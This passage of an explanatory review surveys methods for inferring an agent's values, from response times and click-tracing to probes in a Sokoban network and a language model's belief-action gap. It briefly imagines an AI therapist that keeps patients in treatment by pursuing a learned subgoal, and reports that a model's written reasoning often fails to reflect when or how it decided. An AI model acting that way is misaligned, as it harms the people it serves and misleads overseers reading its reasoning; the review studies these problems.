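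Marklund and Van Roy propose a model of choice that separates rewards from the person's estimate $V$ of what follows, scoring a clip by the rewards in it plus $V$. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and a person prefers the clip in which it moves left because they wrongly believe that the left edge connects to the right. A method that assumes the person is correct infers a large reward at the left edge. The new model can attribute the mistake to $V$ and still recover the reward. But it relies on comparisons between clips that start in different states. An agent choosing its next action compares only futures that start from its current state, and moving a potential from $V$ to the reward leaves all those comparisons unchanged.

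### Narrow and ambitious value learning

For some purposes, a system should learn a person's means. Christiano distinguishes two versions of value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An *ambitious* system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died, and may choose quite different subgoals from the person's. A *narrow* system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It corrects only errors the person would recognise.

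An evaluation function suits the narrow version much better than the ambitious one. It records what the person currently treats as progress, which is what an assistant needs to help with the next step. An ambitious system would need the reward function, or something like it, and would have to apply it to situations nobody has faced. Christiano doubts that people have a single consistent set of wants for such a system to find.

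The obvious objection to the narrow version is that machines will eventually make better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Christiano replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems. People have clear instrumental goals, such as keeping control of the AI systems they use and gaining resources, and a system could pursue these "using all of its ingenuity". It could also help people deliberate about what they want, or carry out plans too complicated for them alone.

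The agent in the stepping-stone example went wrong by pursuing a means with that much ingenuity. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. During treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the system had learned to value the short successes, it might keep producing them rather than cure the patient, since a cured patient would need no more sessions. Its provider would notice and fix the fault, but another subgoal could then cause the same problem.

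Unlike the three-state machine, the system in Christiano's version keeps collecting data and asking its users what they want. This safeguard should work where people can see that progress has stopped. It offers less protection when a plan takes years, or when nobody can judge whether a step still serves its purpose.

### Changing the rules or the thinking time

An observer can look for an agent's aims by changing the circumstances and seeing which preferences persist. Marklund and colleagues describe someone who picks vegetables over ice cream, either for the taste or for health. Offering the person an equally healthy ice cream would help show which. If they switch, they probably chose the vegetables as a means to health.

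The same idea applies to chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learned nine variants of chess from scratch. Its goal was always to win, but the pieces had different values under different rules. If a new rule let the queen move only one square at a time, a player who wanted to win would soon score it much lower, while someone who simply liked having a queen would go on protecting it.

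For noisily optimal agents, Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent before and after a change in the rules or the discount rate can reveal the reward up to a harmless constant. In each environment, their formula expresses the reward in terms of the agent's policy and the unknown values of the states. The reward is the same in both environments, so the observer can set the two expressions equal and solve for the values. With $n$ states, there are $2n$ unknown values. Rolland and colleagues show that the method succeeds exactly when the equations leave only one degree of freedom, which corresponds to the constant, and an observer can check this in advance.

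Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot fully identify an agent's aims, however many experts or environments it observes, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A farmer's actions can show how rain affects the harvest, but not whether the farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because the farmer cannot change the weather.

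These proofs assume that the agent has fully adapted to each environment. An agent that uses a rule of thumb may keep its old scores for a while after the rules change, and meanwhile the scores look like aims. An observer who applies an inferred reward to a new environment has a related problem. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a shaped reward may no longer produce the best behaviour there, and proposes a method for learning rewards that do not depend on the original environment's transitions.

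Changing an agent's thinking time can help show whether it values what its evaluation function measures. A planner that looks $h$ steps ahead adds up the rewards along the way and then adds $\gamma^hV(s_h)$, where $V$ is the evaluation function. With $\gamma=0.9$, the evaluation function's weight is 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after 20. If the search reaches the end of the game, the evaluation function is not used. With ten seconds to think, a chess player who wants to win and one who likes having a queen may both refuse to sacrifice it. With ten minutes, the first may find a checkmate that requires the sacrifice and give up the queen, while the second still refuses.

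A preference that disappears with more thought was probably a rule of thumb, but one that remains is harder to interpret, because a chess player, for example, may still not have found the checkmate. Outside games, the agent's search may never reach the point where the reward arrives, and records of its behavior often end before that point too. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes online most days, passes the exam and gets an internship. A company with the student's browsing history would see mainly the reading.

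An agent's routes can provide further evidence. Sorg and colleagues note that an evaluation function applied at the end of a search depends only on the final state, while rewards can depend on the whole path. If someone regularly walks to a door through the park when a street route is equally long, a score for reaching the door can't explain the choice. The person probably likes the park, if their search extended to the door and the two routes were equally easy to find.

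Means can also become ends. Marklund and colleagues cite research on why desires for food and play seem to be built in, although they contribute only indirectly to reproduction. These desires are evolutionary rules of thumb, but people enjoy eating and playing for their own sake. People still like sweet food where food is plentiful and sugar does more harm than good, so the taste for it counts as an aim by the test of changed rules. Some people would accept that, but others would call the taste a habit they want to lose.

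## What evidence beyond actions adds

Changing the rules or the thinking time gives an observer more actions to study, but the planning behind them stays hidden. Some records contain traces of that planning. Timing data show how long the agent took to act, and a suitably designed task can record which information a person looked up before acting. If the agent is a neural network, a researcher can also inspect its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when choosing an action.

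### Thinking time

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence about two options builds up over time. A running total starts at zero and moves at random, but drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$, which is the difference between the options' values. The person picks the first option if the total reaches $b$ and the second if it reaches $-b$, so a cautious person has a large $b$. The model gives the probability of the first option and the average response time $T$:

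$$P(\text{first option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

The first formula is the softmax rule for two options, with $\beta=2b$, so choices alone again determine only a product, here $bv$. Response times can separate $b$ from $v$. Suppose two people each choose tea over coffee 73% of the time, so that $bv=0.5$ for both. One has $v=0.5$ and $b=1$, and takes 0.92 seconds on average. The other prefers tea half as strongly ($v=0.25$) but is twice as cautious ($b=2$), and takes 3.7 seconds on average.

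Response times are also informative when a preference is strong. With $b=1$, someone with $v=4$ picks the better option 99.97% of the time, and someone with $v=8$ practically always does. Their choices look the same, but the second person decides in half the time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses response times to learn reward functions from fewer comparisons.

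Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, measured how much response times improve predictions, using data from an experiment in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum of money at once and ten dollars later. They fitted the model to 100 choices by each person and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model got 7.54% of the predictions wrong when they fitted it to choices alone and 6.27% when they added response times, a reduction of about one mistake for every two people. For almost 90% of the participants, adding response times also lowered the estimate of how much they discounted delayed money.

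Separating $b$ from $v$ becomes harder when the data come from many anonymous people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can still reveal the group's average preference, which choices alone cannot do when $b$ is unknown. But their proof assumes everyone has the same $b$. If some people are more careful, the method will attribute their slowness to weak preferences. They acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

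An observer can sometimes learn from response times without assuming a particular model of noise. If someone chooses $z$ over $x$ slowly and $z$ over $y$ quickly, they probably prefer $x$ to $y$, even if nobody has offered them that choice. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how to apply this idea when choices and response times both vary. The observer has to compare specific percentiles of the response times, not just the averages, and the right percentiles depend on how often the person chose each option.

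#### Close calls and hard searches

Choosing between tea and coffee requires little or no search, but a chess player may think for a long time because two moves seem equally good, because the position is hard to calculate, or because there is plenty of time left. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, separated these causes in 80,359 moves by professional players. They used a strong chess program to measure how much better the best move was than the second best, and how many positions the program had to examine to reach a fixed search depth.

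Sunde and colleagues estimate that a player thinks about 34 seconds longer when the two best moves are equal than when the best is worth a pawn more. Players also think roughly that much longer when the program has 30 million more positions to examine, or when they have six more minutes on the clock. An observer who knows only that a move took 34 seconds longer than usual can't tell which of these explains the delay. The clock is easy to check, but Sunde and colleagues could measure how close the moves were in value only because the program supplied the value of each move. An observer trying to infer the player's evaluation function doesn't have those values, and has to decide how much of the delay to attribute to the search.

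Each extra minute of thought was associated with a 1.6 percentage point lower chance of playing the program's first choice, after adjusting for the difficulty of the position and the time left. A helper could therefore use slow moves to identify where a player is likely to need assistance, even without knowing why the player was slow.

Thinking time can also be evidence of how deeply an agent searches. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, it compared the move a program picked after searching one step with the move it picked after searching 15. Players thought longer in positions where the deeper search improved the move more, and this relationship was stronger among better players.

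At the fork between L and R, thinking time might distinguish the two-step planner from the one-step planner that makes the same choices, because only the two-step planner has to examine the continuations. If the agent takes longer whenever the states after L and R have more continuations, it is probably examining them. This inference assumes that scoring a state takes about the same time however many continuations it has. Even if the observer learns that the agent looked two steps ahead, thinking time doesn't show which continuations the agent considered or how it scored them.

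People may make little use of a planner's thinking time when they infer its goal. In an experiment reported in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), thinking time only modestly influenced participants' guesses.

### Recorded information search

To find out which continuations people consider, psychologists have designed a task in which considering one takes a visible action. As *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* describes it, participants move a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners, and each location holds a reward. Each reward is hidden until the participant clicks on its location and pays a small fee.

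The clicks show the observer the planning run, so the observer no longer has to average over all the runs that might have led to the same action. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used the clicks to distinguish models of planning that predicted the same final decision.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, treat planning as a series of operations. The best strategy maximises the expected reward from the finished plan, minus a penalty for each operation used to make it. Each model in their study assigns a probability to every possible sequence of operations, so the researchers could compare the models directly with people's clicks. People's planning was broadly consistent with the best strategy and didn't match any single rule of thumb. It also departed systematically from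 the best strategy, which the researchers think may reflect mental limits that their model leaves out.

For example, suppose a web has two corners, each equally likely to hold any whole number of points from 1 to 10, and each click to reveal a corner deducts half a point. A participant clicks on the right-hand corner, finds 9 and goes there. From the clicks, the observer knows that the participant never saw the reward in the left-hand corner, so the choice doesn't show a preference between the two rewards. Stopping was sensible, because a second click would have deducted half a point and raised the reward by only 0.1 points on average.

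Now suppose the participant finds 6 on the right and goes there without another click. A second click would have raised the average reward from 6 to 7 for a fee of 0.5, a net gain of 0.5 points. If the participant understood the odds, they must have found the effort of clicking at least as bad as losing 0.5 points. An observer who saw only the spider's route would have learned nothing about how much the participant disliked that effort.

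The clicks therefore remove much of the ambiguity about search, but this task leaves almost no evaluation function to infer, because the experimenter has written the value of each location on the screen. A chess player has to judge each position they consider, and a record of those positions doesn't include the judgements. Researchers could add evaluation to the task by hiding pictures or descriptions that participants have to judge for themselves. The observer would then know which options each person had compared, and could infer the scores the person gave them from the final choices, much as Loftin and Roberts could if they were able to see their agent's roll-outs.

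The task may also change the planning it records. Paying for each look makes people decide deliberately whether to think further, which they may not do when planning in their heads. A participant can also click on a distant corner without first imagining the route to it. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* compares clicking to looking at a map before a road trip, but someone who knows the roads well may plan quite differently. Researchers could test this by showing people the same webs with every reward visible and checking whether a model fitted to the clicks still predicts their routes.

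Eye-tracking, as in the four-in-a-row study, avoids the fee, but a player can look at one square while thinking about another.

A record of what an agent has seen can also help the observer work out its mistaken beliefs, like those of the person who walked to a closed café. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an agent looking for food in two boxes whose changing colours gave unreliable hints about what was inside. The agent was wrong about how often food appeared and disappeared. The method inferred these beliefs, along with the agent's rewards and costs, from its actions and the colours it had seen. It doesn't assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, but it still assumes that the agent plans almost optimally given those beliefs.

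### Plans inside a trained network

Researchers can look for planning in an artificial agent without adding clicks or fees. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It received the board, ran three rounds of internal computation and chose a move.

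The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations, on the 32 activations at each square of the 8-by-8 board. The probes predicted whether and from which direction the player would later step onto the square, and whether and in which direction a box would leave it. They did far better than probes that received only the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

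The routes also changed as the network computed. In the researchers' examples, the network extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

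A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the player down the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random changes of the same size. Edits to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

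This is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than behaviour could provide. A one-step planner that made the same moves would not need to represent the rest of the route, so editing that representation should not affect its behaviour. An observer can also see some routes that the network considered and abandoned, which its moves never show.

The probes, however, found plans, not the scores the network uses to compare them. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from examples in which it drops a bad route for a better one. In a program such as AlphaZero, the evaluation function is a separate component that researchers can read directly. Many other game-playing networks have an output that estimates future reward, but training uses this output to judge the network's moves, and the network can choose a move without using it. To show that a number inside the network is the evaluation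 function, researchers would have to change it for one candidate plan and find that this made the network more or less likely to adopt that plan. Even then, the number might be only an estimate of progress, like the nine points assigned to a queen in chess.

### What a language model represents and what it does

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined internal evidence with IRL. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through a 9-by-9 grid shown as text to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 3,194 such decisions and, for comparison, had the model choose without any reasoning.

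Okcu and colleagues described each state $s$ by the average of the model's activations there, $\phi(s)$, and assumed its value was a weighted sum of those averages, $g(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$. They fitted the weights to the model's actions by maximum entropy IRL with a one-step search, in which the softmax rule compares the values of the states that each move leads to. For states held out from fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of the actions chosen without reasoning and 45.2% of those chosen after reasoning. Random guessing would predict 25%. They caution against comparing the two results directly, because without reasoning the model chose some directions much more often than others. Always guessing the most common direction might therefore predict more than 29.2% of those actions.

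In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the model's activations predicted good moves much better than they predicted the model's own moves. With the same activations and fitting procedure, accuracy was 96.0% for the actions of a planner that always takes a shortest path and 45.4% for the model's actions. Some of this difference may be noise, since sampling makes a language model's answers less consistent than a planner's. But the result is also a reason for caution about reading an agent's values from its activations. The researchers could extract an accurate ranking of the moves from the activations, but the model often didn't act on it.

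#### Measuring the gap

To measure how far the model's actions departed from what it represented, the researchers trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, these probes give a probability $q(s)$ for each state the model might believe it is in. Write $s_a$ for the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The *belief-action gap* for a chosen action $a$ is

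$$\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(s_{a'})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(s_a)\big],$$

the value the model gives up by not taking the best action for that belief. Suppose the probes put 80% on one square and 20% on another. Moving up leads to a state worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving left leads to a state worth 1 from either. Up is worth 1.6 on average and left is worth 1, so if the model moves left, the gap is 0.6.

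The average gap over all decisions fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% after. The model's actions therefore became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even as those beliefs became vaguer, so a clearer picture of the grid probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because $g$ is inferred from the same actions that are then compared with it. If the one-step model fits those actions badly, they will look inconsistent with $g$ even if the language model followed its own values perfectly. The fit was worse for actions chosen without reasoning, which could explain part of the larger gap there. Okcu and colleagues describe $g$ as an inferred preference structure, not the language model's true value function, and say their measurements do not identify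 the cause of each failure.

More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked in a separate query whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly answered that it was. An observer who assumed that the model acted on everything it could report would have to conclude that its evaluation function favored hitting the wall. But the model may have worked out that the direction was blocked only when asked, and not used that information when it chose its move.

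#### Reasoning in words

A language model's written reasoning looks like planning in plain English. It may mention several moves, follow some of them for a few steps and give reasons for rejecting others. However, the model performs a lot of computation for every word it writes, and the words need not describe that computation. Okcu and colleagues cite earlier work on this point, and their own experiments show how the text and the choice can fail to match.

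Researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify the sentence in which the model settled on its move. The forced choice had stabilised before that sentence in about 99.9% of these decisions, usually by several hundred words. Much of the later reasoning therefore discussed a choice that the model would already have made if asked. This doesn't prove that the model had finished deciding, since the researchers could identify the last change of preference only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual choice a probability above 0.9, its preferred direction changed again later in about 9% of cases.

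The text still influences the action. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the action from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original action 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence in favour of its second choice usually made it switch. Pushing its activations towards a chosen action succeeded 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. The edits to the Sokoban network had worked far more reliably, so how easily researchers can change a plan from inside seems to depend on the network and on where they intervene.

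Written reasoning can show some of the continuations that a language model considered, and changing the text can test whether they affected its choice. It doesn't show which others the model considered without writing them down. A sentence such as "going left is better because it is closer to the key" also doesn't establish that distance to the key is part of the model's evaluation function. To test that, researchers would have to move the key and see whether the model's choices change as that reason predicts.
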